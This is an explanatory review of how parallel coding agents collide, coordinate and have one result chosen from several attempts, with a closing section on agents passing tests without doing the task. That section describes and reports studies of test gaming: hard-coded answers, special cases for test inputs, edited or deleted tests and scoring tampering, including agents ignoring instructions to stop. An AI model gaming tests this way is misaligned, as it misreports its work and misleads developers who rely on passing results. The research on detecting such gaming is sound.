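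Mediratta and colleagues read every failed Opus 4.8 run in the single-agent and parallel setups. They separated competence failures, in which an agent's code doesn't do what its request required, from integration failures, in which both patches work alone but no available combination passes. Competence failures made up 92% of the single agent's failures. In the parallel setups, 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks were integration failures, and nearly all of these caused a Git conflict that a developer would have seen.

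Complementary tasks failed less often, but their failures were harder to notice. In 53% of them, the patches merged successfully but had mismatched names, function arguments or data formats, like the list and the dictionary.

The researchers built both benchmarks to contain conflicts, so neither measures how often ordinary parallel work fails. In CooperBench, the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks. Mediratta's team discarded any contradictory task if Git could combine its separate reference solutions into working code. The 16% therefore applies to pairs of requests that conflict, which are probably a minority of all pairs.

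### Messages, merge tools and edit history

Telling agents about each other had little effect, and ordinary messages recovered only part of the loss. In the best messaging setup for Opus 4.8, agents used inboxes in Redis, a data store, and were asked to settle each intended change before continuing. This setup reached 32% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones. On contradictory tasks, it also used 2.23 times as many price-weighted tokens as a single agent given both requests.

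In contradictory tasks, 88% of the Opus agents' conversations dealt with the disputed code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But the agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their turn. They read fewer than a quarter of the messages before making their first edit, and never read about a third. Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct design, for example because one agent reordered import lines and caused a conflict, or because each agent left the merging to the other.

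Faster delivery alone would probably not solve this. CooperBench automatically inserts each message into the recipient's next prompt, and its agents did no better with messages than without them. Those agents used older models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Giving each agent its partner's full request made a much larger difference, raising success on contradictory requests to 56%. In 85% of these conversations, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. Runs in which they chose an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Sometimes one agent implemented both requests and the other withdrew, which loses the benefit of having two agents.

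Better merging recovered fewer failures. For unaware Opus agents on contradictory tasks, applying both patches in turn succeeded in 10% of cases, Git's normal merge in 14%, and having a small model resolve any conflicts in 16%. The small model helped the open-weight agents more, raising their success from 9% to 19%. The percentages in the table count a task as solved if any of the three methods worked, so a team that relies on Git alone can expect somewhat lower results.

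Agents that took turns deleted more of each other's work when they could see the edit history. When the history showed who had made which edits, the share of hand-offs in which an agent deleted at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often took their predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Without the history, they were more likely to treat the same code as existing behavior and extend it. The history also made it easier to restore an old version. In runs where each agent had two turns, the share in which one agent deleted the other's lines and the other put them back rose from 15% to 39%.

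### What taking turns costs

A single hand-off, in which the second agent starts from the first one's finished code, recovered most of the loss for Opus 4.8. Success rose from 16% to 54% on contradictory tasks and from 57% to 77% on complementary ones. The gain on complementary tasks could be due to chance, since Opus attempted only 35 of them, but all six open-weight combinations improved significantly. The hand-off used about as many tokens as parallel work. Giving both agents another turn raised token use considerably without a clear benefit.

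The order of the agents can matter too. With the open-weight models, contradictory success was 60% when the agent with the original SWE-Bench Pro request went first and 46% when it went second.

The main drawback of handling tasks one at a time is delay. Mediratta and colleagues note that the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others. A team can instead queue only the tasks that would change the same files. Subramanian and colleagues simulated both approaches using records of 19,397 past pull requests from 97 repositories. Handling every pull request one at a time increased the total time by a median of 167%. Delaying only those that would overlap increased it by 33%, though this required perfect knowledge of the future. A trained predictor that used only the information available when each pull request opened avoided 92% of the overlaps and added 65% to the total time.

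These estimates come from old records, in which agents cannot react to a delay. The simulation also counted shared files, many of which would never have caused a failure. Still, it suggests that a team can avoid most overlaps without giving up parallel work altogether.

### Planning before the edits

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, compares planning with the more common approach of warning an agent when somebody else edits a related file. His planner works as follows:

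1. For each task, it takes a list of the files the agent will change and the interfaces its code will rely on.
2. It gives each disputed file a single owner and tells other agents to put their work elsewhere.
3. It lets tasks run at the same time only if their files don't overlap.
4. It merges a change to an interface before the code that uses it, and tells the agents writing that code what the new interface will look like.

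Muku first replaced the agents with scripts that made predetermined edits. Across nine scenarios, the merged code worked in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with planning. Warnings did as well as planning when the scripts worked one after another, but when they worked at the same time, the warnings came too late to prevent the damage. Planning's perfect score follows almost by definition, because scripts that stay out of each other's files cannot produce textual conflicts. Muku acknowledges this and argues that the real question is whether live agents obey the plan.

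In the main test with real agents, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents and renamed it, while another wrote code to add up invoices. The patches merged without conflicts, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field.

| Model | Runs per setup | Worked without coordination | Worked with warnings | Worked with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
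| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In a separate test, five out of five Opus agents also stayed out of a file that the plan had assigned to somebody else.

The comparison gives planning an advantage, because the plan spelled out the new field while the warnings only indicated that a teammate might be editing something. Muku notes that he cannot separate the effects of earlier timing and better information, and he did not try a late but detailed warning. The ParallACT results suggest that the information matters a lot, because agents gained little from learning that a partner existed and much more from reading its request.

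Muku also wrote the lists of files and interfaces himself, and he was testing his own system. In practice, someone has to predict these lists before any code exists. A planner cannot schedule around a dependency missing from the lists, such as the one that broke the Lua interpreter in Lyu's experiments.

According to Mediratta and colleagues, a central manager in Geng and Neubig's system CAID (2026) plans subtasks that depend on one another, and separate workers carry them out in isolated copies of the codebase. This suits one large job, but for Ana and Ben, somebody would have to collect both requests before the manager could plan the work.

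### Claiming tasks so that agents don't repeat them

Agents can also waste effort by doing the same task twice. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested his own remedy, a tool called grite that stores a shared task list inside the Git repository. In the experiment, up to 32 scripts replaced the coding agents. They picked abstract tasks from a common pool and marked them complete without writing any code.

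With 32 scripts and no coordination, 78% of completed work repeated what another script had already finished. Locks on individual tasks lowered this to 64%. The repetition stopped only when the scripts could also check which tasks were complete. They then finished 8 different tasks per round, up from 2.33 without coordination.

A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent releases it, another can start the same task again. Carlini's agents also released their locks, but they could see from the test results which problems remained. Real agents might likewise notice that a feature already exists, so they would probably repeat less work than Sarkar's scripts did.

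Comparing changed files is a poor way to detect duplicate work. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of those pairs had no changed file in common. Similar titles don't prove that two agents did the same job, but agents that did may well have put their code in different files, in which case Git would merge both versions.

### Checking for conflicts with trial merges

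Checking whether two agents changed the same files also misses many textual conflicts. Subramanian and colleagues examined 715 pairs of pull requests and found that 167 conflicted when merged. In 79 of those 167 pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests changed no files in common. The researchers deliberately included many pairs from different coding agents, so the percentage may not hold for agent-written changes in general.

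The cause is how Git chooses its starting point. Suppose Ana's agent starts on Monday and edits `sort_names`. On Tuesday, a colleague merges a different edit to the same lines into main. Ben's agent starts from the new main on Wednesday and changes only the contact page. Ana's and Ben's pull requests have no files in common. But Git compares both branches with their merge base, which is Monday's code, and Ben's branch also contains the colleague's edit to `sort_names`. Git therefore reports a conflict between Ana's branch and Ben's.

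To confirm this explanation, the researchers tried to rebuild both patches from the shared merge base. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Some of the conflicts may have little to do with the second agent, since Ana would have run into the same problem by merging her old branch into main. It is unclear from the data how many cases were like hers.

One simple rule predicts a conflict whenever both branches have changed the same file since their merge base, whoever made the edits. It caught 95% of the conflicts in a test set of other repositories. The third of branch pairs that the best model rated riskiest contained 83% of the conflicts.

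Git can perform a trial merge without changing either branch. In Subramanian and colleagues' records, this took a median of 0.02 seconds, so checking all 28 pairs among eight agents would typically take about half a second. They therefore recommend checking every pair when the branches are available locally, and using predictions only to decide which slower checks to run first.

A trial merge would still miss the conflict between the list and the dictionary. To find it, a team has to build the combined program and run an integration test, which can take far longer than a merge. Testing all 28 pairs would take 28 runs and miss faults that appear only when three changes are combined. If the team follows Superset's advice to merge one branch at a time and test after each merge, eight branches need only eight test runs, and each run covers all the changes merged so far.

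## How is one result chosen from several attempts?

In best-of-N, a selector keeps only one of the N attempts, whereas Ana's and Ben's patches both had to go into the program. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the N attempts is correct, rises with each extra attempt. But the user gains nothing if the selector keeps a wrong patch instead of a correct one.

Much of the research on selectors uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from GitHub. Each comes with hidden tests, and a patch counts as correct if it passes them.

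### Comparing patches by hand

The simplest method is to let the user choose. In June 2025, Gülen reported in *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task* (2025) that OpenAI was testing a way to get several solutions from Codex at once and pick one. Users can request up to four attempts from the command line, according to Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026). They then open each patch separately and choose one without help, as Vaughan notes in *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026). OpenAI's *Command line options* lists the cloud commands as experimental.

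With `/best-of-n`, Cursor also leaves the decision to the user. Cursor had already added a judge in version 2.2 of the editor, a model that looked at all the results once every agent had finished. According to Cursor, the judge recommended one result and explained the choice in a comment.

In Mux, a tool from the company Coder, the parent agent doesn't just choose one attempt. It waits for all of them and then, according to Coder, "synthesizes the strongest result". For code, this could mean a new patch that none of the original agents has tested, so it would need to be tested too.

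These features did not always work. In the Cursor forum thread *Parallel Agents Don't Allow Selection*, a user with a January 2026 version had several models debug the same problem but could not choose one model's fix, and Cursor's staff confirmed that the interface had no option to do so. Its buttons only marked the whole job as fixed or continued it, so the user had to copy the code by hand or switch between worktrees. A month after the feature launched, another user wrote in *How to access multi-agent judging?* that they had never seen the judge's recommendation, and staff mentioned known display bugs. After version 3 came out in April, several users told Cursor that agents were changing the main copy instead of the worktree. Forum complaints can't show how common these problems were.

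Patches that use different file names and structures are hard to compare line by line, and better buttons in the interface would not change that. A user in the thread *Cursor 2.2* complained that the agents sometimes chose wildly different names and structures for the same task.

### Choosing with tests

A team can avoid much of this reading by running its existing tests on every patch and discarding any patch that fails. This removes patches that break old behavior, but it is less useful for judging new behavior, which the old tests seldom cover. For instance, if the tests use only lowercase names, the club's correct patch passes, but so do the one that returns lowercase names and the one that still sorts by case.

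A model can write new tests from the request, but these tests may contain mistakes, and they don't help to choose a patch if every patch passes or every patch fails. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests help in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. Qwen3-32B attempted each SWE-bench Verified task 16 times, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored the code and wrote tests for ranking the patches. Choosing at random solved 22.6% of the tasks, and choosing with the new tests solved 33.6%. Always choosing a correct patch when there was one would have solved 51.4%.

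### Why more attempts do not remove selector error

A short calculation shows why a gap like this can persist however many attempts a team pays for. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p. The selector accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The chance that it accepts any given attempt is therefore

a = pt + (1 − p)f

The first term covers correct attempts and the second covers wrong ones. With N attempts, the chance that the selector accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − a)^N. If it delivers one of the accepted attempts at random, that attempt is correct with probability pt/a. Multiplying the two gives the chance of delivering correct code:

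[1 − (1 − a)^N] · pt/a

If p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, which describes a fairly good selector, then a = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 and pt/a = 0.36/0.48 = 0.75.

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance of delivering correct code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

Only the bracketed term depends on N, and it cannot exceed 1. Extra attempts make the selector more likely to accept something, but a quarter of what it accepts is still wrong. Going from four attempts to eight doubles the cost and adds about 5 points.

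A better selector raises the limit, mainly by accepting fewer wrong patches. Halving f to 0.1 raises the limit from 75% to 86%, while accepting every correct patch (t = 1) raises it only to 77%. The limit is lower for hard tasks. If only one attempt in ten is correct, the original selector delivers correct code at most a third of the time, because most of the attempts it chooses from are wrong.

The formula makes three assumptions:

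- The attempts succeed or fail independently, each with the same probability.
- The selector's mistakes on different attempts are independent too.
- The selector delivers nothing if it rejects every attempt. Delivering a rejected attempt anyway would add 4 points for a single attempt and less than 1 point for four.

It also describes a selector that only accepts or rejects patches. A selector that scores patches and picks the highest can get worse as the number of attempts, N, grows. If a few wrong patches earn the very best scores, a larger group is more likely to include one of them.

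### What happens when errors are shared

The attempts usually come from the same model and the same request, so they are unlikely to be independent. If the 40% success rate arises because the model always solves two tasks in five and never solves the rest, coverage stays at 40% however many attempts it makes. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) call the tasks a model cannot solve "blind spots" and prove that coverage approaches a ceiling set by what the model can produce at all, which may be well below 100%.

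Shared selector errors have a different effect. Suppose f averages 0.2 because the tests always miss the relevant mistake on one task in five and always catch it on the other four. With eight attempts, the team delivers correct code for 97% of the well-tested tasks and about 38% of the badly tested ones, or 85% overall. That is better than the 75% calculated above because the errors affect fewer tasks. But no number of attempts would raise the rate on the badly tested tasks above about 38%.

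Choosing patches by their test results works worst when the patches and the tests share a misreading of the task, because the tests then tend to reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. With t = 0.2 and f = 0.9 on such a task, choosing from eight attempts this way yields correct code only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for picking a patch at random.

One remedy is to use different models. Vaughan notes that patches from the same model at the same setting tend to be similar, and shows how to configure Codex to collect attempts from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Cursor's command also takes a list of models. Mixing models should make the errors less alike, although different models can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

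### Agreement among attempts

A program can also choose a result by looking for agreement among the attempts. If seven of ten agents answer 42 to an arithmetic problem, the program can count the votes and choose 42. But two correct patches rarely contain identical text, so researchers look for the patch that most resembles the others.

Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, chose the patch that was most similar, on average, to the other attempts. They measured similarity by comparing the lines each patch adds and deletes. If one patch changes four lines, another changes five, and three of the changes are the same, the two patches share 3 of 6 distinct changes, so their similarity is 0.5. With four attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's gpt-oss models had an average success rate of 48.0% with this method, compared with 44.9% when the patch was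 chosen at random.

They also developed a method that compares the model's internal activity instead of the patches' text. The models are mixtures of experts, which pass each word or word fragment through only a few of their many subnetworks. The method compares which subnetworks are active at the points in each patch where the model is least certain what to write next. It reached 48.2%, practically the same result. Its main advantage was that it could still rank the patches when the text scores tied for first place, which happened on 16.5% to 47.4% of tasks, depending on the model and its settings.

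Agreement is more informative when the attempts reached their answers separately. Chen and colleagues' agent also considered 16 possible next actions at each step. Agreement among these actions did little to predict which would succeed, since all 16 were based on the same history. Agreement between separately run attempts was somewhat more useful. When the researchers paired a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task, the successful one had the higher agreement score in about 66% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

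Separate attempts still share the bug report, and often the model. If most of the club's agents read "ignore case" as an instruction to return lowercase names, the vote will favor the lowercase patch.

### Running every test against every patch

*TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) combines generated tests with agreement. Four agents each write a patch and a test, and the system runs all four tests on all four patches. Each agent sees how its test did on every patch and how its patch did on every test, then revises both. After three rounds, the system discards tests that pass on the original, faulty code, because they cannot have detected the bug. From the rest, it chooses the test that passes on the most patches as the final test.

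The club's three patches show how this works and how it can go wrong. Each agent tests its own understanding of the request, and the third tests the Z-to-A option with only lowercase names.

| Test written by the agent with | Original code | Correct patch | Lowercase patch | Case-sensitive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct patch | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| The lowercase patch | fails | fails | passes | fails |
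| The case-sensitive patch | fails | passes | passes | passes |

All three tests fail on the original code, so none is discarded. The third test wins the vote because it passes on the most patches, but it can't detect either mistake about case. Counting the tests each patch passes doesn't identify the correct patch either, because it and the lowercase patch each pass two.

This is a constructed example, and the method did well in its main experiment on SWT-Bench Verified, where an agent has to write a test that reproduces a reported bug. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 77.4% of tasks without feedback from other agents. After three rounds of TEX, a randomly chosen test was right 84.4% of the time, and the vote raised this to 86.4%. A perfect selector would have reached 89.2%. About 7 of the 9 points gained came from agents improving their work in response to the results, and the other 2 came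 from choosing among the finished tests.

The first round produced nearly all of the improvement from feedback. Running all three rounds costs 12 times as much as running a single agent. Gokul and colleagues estimate that stopping after the first would cut that cost by 67% and lose 0.3 points.

The benefit for fixing bugs was smaller. The share of correct patches rose from 57.8% to 59.8%, while coverage with four attempts fell from 68.4% to 67.9%. All of these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Gokul and colleagues also warn that if every agent misses the same kind of bug, running the agents' tests on each other's patches will not reveal it.

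### Models that score patches

A judge model can read the request and a patch and estimate whether the patch is correct, without running any code. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5 scored each patch from Qwen3-32B after seeing only the problem description and the patch. The patches it chose solved 37.1% of tasks, compared with 33.6% using generated tests.

The judge can be smaller than the model that wrote the code. *FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to choose among recorded attempts by the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B. The attempts came from a public collection called CoderForge, with eight for nearly all of the 100 tasks. The judge read the task and the recent part of each attempt's record, then estimated the chance that the final code would pass the hidden tests. Picking the attempt with the highest estimate solved 74 tasks, while random choice would solve 54.9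 on average.

Panchal tried to reduce the computation needed for such judging. He trained small add-ons to reproduce the full judge's estimates from only the first 24 of its 36 layers. The two versions solved 74.4 and 74.6 of the 100 tasks on average, about as many as the full judge, though they chose a different attempt from it on 60 to 69 tasks. Since most attempts were correct, a different choice could often still be correct. Another published scoring model, used without further training, solved only 44 tasks, fewer than random choice.

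A model's attempts can also be ranked by its confidence while writing them. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods with voting and with a knockout tournament, in which a model compares small groups of attempts until one is left. The best method measured confidence at each word, which is high when the model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation. It then kept the attempt with the highest average confidence across all its words.

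With eight attempts per task, this method solved 45.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the model's 39.4% in the main test, which used no selection. Coverage rose steadily with more attempts, but most selectors showed small or inconsistent gains. The tournaments worked fairly well with two candidates but became less accurate with larger groups, and a larger judge did not help much.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments can make a weak judge more reliable. If a judge picks the better of two patches 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this for larger groups of candidates. But a model that misunderstands the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in every vote, so real judges may fall well short of these figures. If the judge prefers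 the worse patch more often than not, adding votes makes the wrong choice more likely.

A selector got good results by first having a model reject weak patches and then comparing the remaining ones in pairs. With eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano, it solved 76.4% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 79.0% coverage, which is the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved. A separate single attempt solved 67.0%. On a fixed set of attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the selector recovered 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%, when it was given more of the repository's code.

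### Rubrics

Instead of asking for an overall score, a team can give the judge a checklist for the task. In Raghavendra and colleagues' method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the repository and writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The criteria cover four areas:

- whether the edits are limited to what the task needs;
- whether the patch does what the request asked;
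- whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening the tests;
- whether the code should run as intended.

GPT-5 then marks each criterion as met or not met. A patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For the club, the rubric might contain "sorts without regard to case" (weight 3), "can sort from Z to A" (3), "returns names as the members wrote them" (2) and "changes no unrelated files" (1). The correct patch scores 9/9. The lowercase patch scores 7/9 if it includes the Z-to-A option, and the case-sensitive patch scores 6/9. Without the third criterion, the lowercase patch would tie with the correct one, so the choice depends on which criteria the rubric's writer thought to include.

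The rubrics did better than the other selectors in the study.

| Selector, 16 attempts per task | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Similarity to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 scoring the patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
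| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The comparison shows that rubrics can be a good way to use a strong model as a selector, but not that selecting is the best use of that model. *Klear-AgentForge* lists Sonnet 4.5 as solving 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by itself with a simple harness, which is more than a perfect selector could have achieved with the 16 Qwen3-Coder attempts. The harnesses differed, but a team with access to Sonnet 4.5 might have gotten better results by letting it write the patch.

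Rubrics also disagree with tests, sometimes usefully. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the failed criteria for patches that passed the hidden tests but received a low rubric score. It judged 54% of these criteria to raise a substantial objection, for example that the patch missed the cause of the bug or an unusual input. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, often because the rubric insisted on one particular way of making the fix. GPT-5 had also done the grading, so people checking the same cases might have reached different percentages.

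### Agents that gather evidence

A judge that only reads an agent's record has to rely on what the agent chose to look at and write down. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined scores from LLM-as-a-Verifier, a method that uses this kind of judge, on 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each task had five attempts, some successful and some not. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, 139 of the 180 scores were between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 tasks, the two highest scores differed by less than 0.02.

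Selection depends only on the order of the scores, and when scores are this close, small random errors can change that order. The judge chose a successful attempt on only 24 of the 36 tasks.

Sun and colleagues' alternative has agents run checks on the finished work:

1. One agent breaks the attempt's record into separate claims.
2. Another writes down what the task requires. It does not see the attempt, so an agent that did only half the job cannot influence the requirements.
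3. A critic looks for missing requirements and for ones so strict that they would rule out correct work.
4. Other agents propose a check for each requirement, run it on a saved copy of the result, and review the evidence.
5. An ordinary program turns the evidence into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted", and ranks the attempts.

With the same Luna model, this method got 30 of the 36 tasks right, six more than LLM-as-a-Verifier. The lead shrinks to about two tasks when the older method uses its best published setup, which has a different model. The scoring rule also favors the new method, because the verdicts often allow ties and a task counts as solved if any attempt tied for first place is correct. For some of the 30 tasks, a user may therefore still have had to choose between tied attempts.

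Choosing an attempt can go wrong even when agents run the code. In two of the six failures, wrong work passed checks that relied on files the attempt itself had produced. In another two, the verifier read the task too literally and rejected the only correct attempt. In the last two, the system could not run the decisive check, for example because the check needed an image-processing model that wasn't available.

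The same checks can help an agent while it is still working. When Luna received the results of failed checks, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63. It solved 16 more tasks but failed 6 that it had solved without the feedback. The runs took about ten times as long, however, and Sun and colleagues did not test the plain agent with the same amount of computing.

### What a perfect selector means

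All of these papers compare their selectors with an upper bound, the score of a perfect selector, but they define it over different sets of tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues include every task in SWE-bench Verified and count a task as solved if any of the 16 attempts passes the hidden tests. *Klear-AgentForge* uses the same definition under the name pass@N. Gokul and colleagues also count a task as solved if any of the four attempts is correct, but they include only 433 of the 500 tasks, leaving out those with unreliable tests.

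Panchal included only tasks with at least one passing and one failing attempt, so a perfect selector would score 100 out of 100. Sun and colleagues report results for all tasks and for only the mixed ones, where some attempts passed and others failed. On all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, their method solved 80 and a perfect selector would have solved 86. But on 50 of those tasks all five attempts were correct, so any selector would have succeeded. On the 36 mixed tasks, their method solved 30.

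A fairer way to compare selectors is to divide each one's improvement over random choice by the improvement a perfect selector would make. Tasks on which all attempts succeed or all fail do not affect this ratio, because every selector does equally well on them.

| Experiment | Attempts | Random choice | Selector | Perfect selector | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
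| Rubrics, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Rejection and paired comparison, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Panchal's teacher, CoderForge | 8 | 54.9% | 74% | 100% | 42% |
| TEX vote on bug-reproducing tests | 4 | 84.4% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 42% |

For GPT-5.4 nano, the random-choice figure comes from the separate single attempt. The experiments used different models, tasks and numbers of attempts, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. All of these selectors missed part of the possible gain, from about a fifth to about three fifths.

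Even the perfect selector can choose a faulty attempt if the benchmark's tests miss the fault. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a fast function that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and a matching eigenvector, which must together satisfy a given equation. One attempt passed the official tests, which check correctness on only one matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues' verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the result broke the equation. The matrix contained numbers around 10^23, which few users would enter, but the task did not rule them out. The benchmark would still count rejecting the attempt because of this error as a mistake.

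## How do agents pass tests without doing the task?

A selector that keeps whichever patch passes its tests may keep one that doesn't work, because an agent can sometimes pass the tests without writing working code, as in the club's example of the stored list of names. In published experiments, agents did something like this on between zero and 92% of tasks. The 92% comes from tests that contradicted themselves, so no program that did the task could have passed them.

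### Four kinds of gaming

Test gaming takes four main forms:

- Hard-coded answers: the program returns stored outputs instead of computing them. The answers may be in the program itself or in a test file that it reads.
- Special cases for known inputs: the program does some real work but treats inputs from the tests differently. The club's function might go on sorting by letter codes except when the list contains "adam".
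- Altered or deleted tests: the agent removes a test or changes it to expect what the faulty program returns, in this case Bea, Zoe, adam.
- Interference with the scoring environment: the agent tampers with the software that runs the tests or records their results, so that a failure counts as a pass.

A test with new names usually exposes the first two methods. Altered tests do little harm if the team runs its own copy of the tests. Interference is harder to guard against, because it can also falsify the results of hidden tests if the agent's code runs in the same environment as those tests.

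### Mistakes that look like gaming

An agent can also fit its code too closely to the visible tests while honestly trying to solve the problem. Suppose the club's function ignores case only in the first letter of each name. It sorts adam, Bea and Zoe correctly but puts MacDonald before Macadam. The members' list is wrong, as it would be with stored answers. But one more visible test would probably lead this agent to fix the function, whereas an agent that stores answers could store another one.

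An agent can also fail a hidden test because the request was ambiguous. The agent that returned lowercase names may have understood "ignore case" as asking for that, so its failure does not show that it tried to cheat.

Some code is hard to classify. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses the term "heuristic solution" for a program that has some structured approach but doesn't solve the whole problem. One example solves small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right.

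The tests can be wrong too. An agent that corrects a faulty test after being told to leave the tests alone has broken an instruction, but its program may be correct. Researchers differ on what counts as cheating, so their rates are hard to compare.

### Why training can encourage it

Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and behavior that earned a reward becomes more likely. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, hard-coded answers earn as much as a real solution. On tasks the model can hardly ever solve, gaming the tests may be the only behavior that earns a reward.

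*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several shortcuts that training can reward, including finding the original fix online or in leftover project data. Developers can remove known leaks before training starts, but a model may find unexpected ones as it improves during training.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced test gaming by training four small open-weight models on programming-contest problems with a test setup that three known tricks could fool. When the prompt described the tricks, more and more programs passed this setup, while almost none passed a stricter check. Prompts that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it. All four models also learned to game the tests when the prompt did not mention the tricks and the models had only read about the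 testing software in earlier training.

Developers can try to withhold the reward for patches that game the tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers tested each patch in a separate environment and removed project history that could reveal the reference solution. A model then examined every patch that passed, and any it judged to be gamed received no reward.

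### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming without having to guess what an agent intended, by using tasks that an agent cannot pass while following the instructions. It includes two versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The one-off version changes one expected answer so that it contradicts the request. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer.

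The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times per task. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

Models also differed in their methods. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as making a function return different values depending on how many times the tests had called it. These workarounds left the test files unchanged, so a check for edits to those files would have missed them.

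In this experiment, agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to understand the code before it can take a shortcut.

A pass on these tasks shows that the agent broke an instruction, but its program may still be correct. If the agent only restored the correct answer in an altered test, the program may do exactly what the request asked. Gabor and colleagues argue that such a correction can even be desirable. The 76% shows that GPT-5 often resolved a contradiction by itself when its instructions told it to stop, but it isn't a rate of faulty code. A developer who saw only the passing result would not know about the contradiction.

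### Problems that an agent can solve

EvilGenie tests whether agents also cheat when they don't have to. Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The tests were sound for all but nine, where they rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The agent got a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, a test program and about 70% of the test cases. The researchers kept the remaining cases, up to ten per problem, as hidden tests and didn't tell the agent about them. The agent had ten minutes and could edit every file in the folder.

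| Result | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests: honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Sound tests: honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Sound tests: hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Sound tests: altered test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Sound tests: deleted test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Sound tests: heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
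| Flawed tests: hard-coded answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Clear gaming was rare on sound problems and common on flawed ones, though nine problems are too few to give a precise rate. Much more of Claude's incomplete code came from heuristic solutions than from stored answers. Gemini deleted the test file only after its correct programs had passed, perhaps because it had learned in training to clean up after itself. The researchers considered this undesirable but did not count it as gaming.

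All three agents used 2025 models. In a separate comparison that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend in gaming over time across all models. Gaming declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they may now do it on harder tasks than the benchmark contains.

The study also compared three ways to detect gaming: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and models that read the final program. A person then reviewed 27 suspicious cases.

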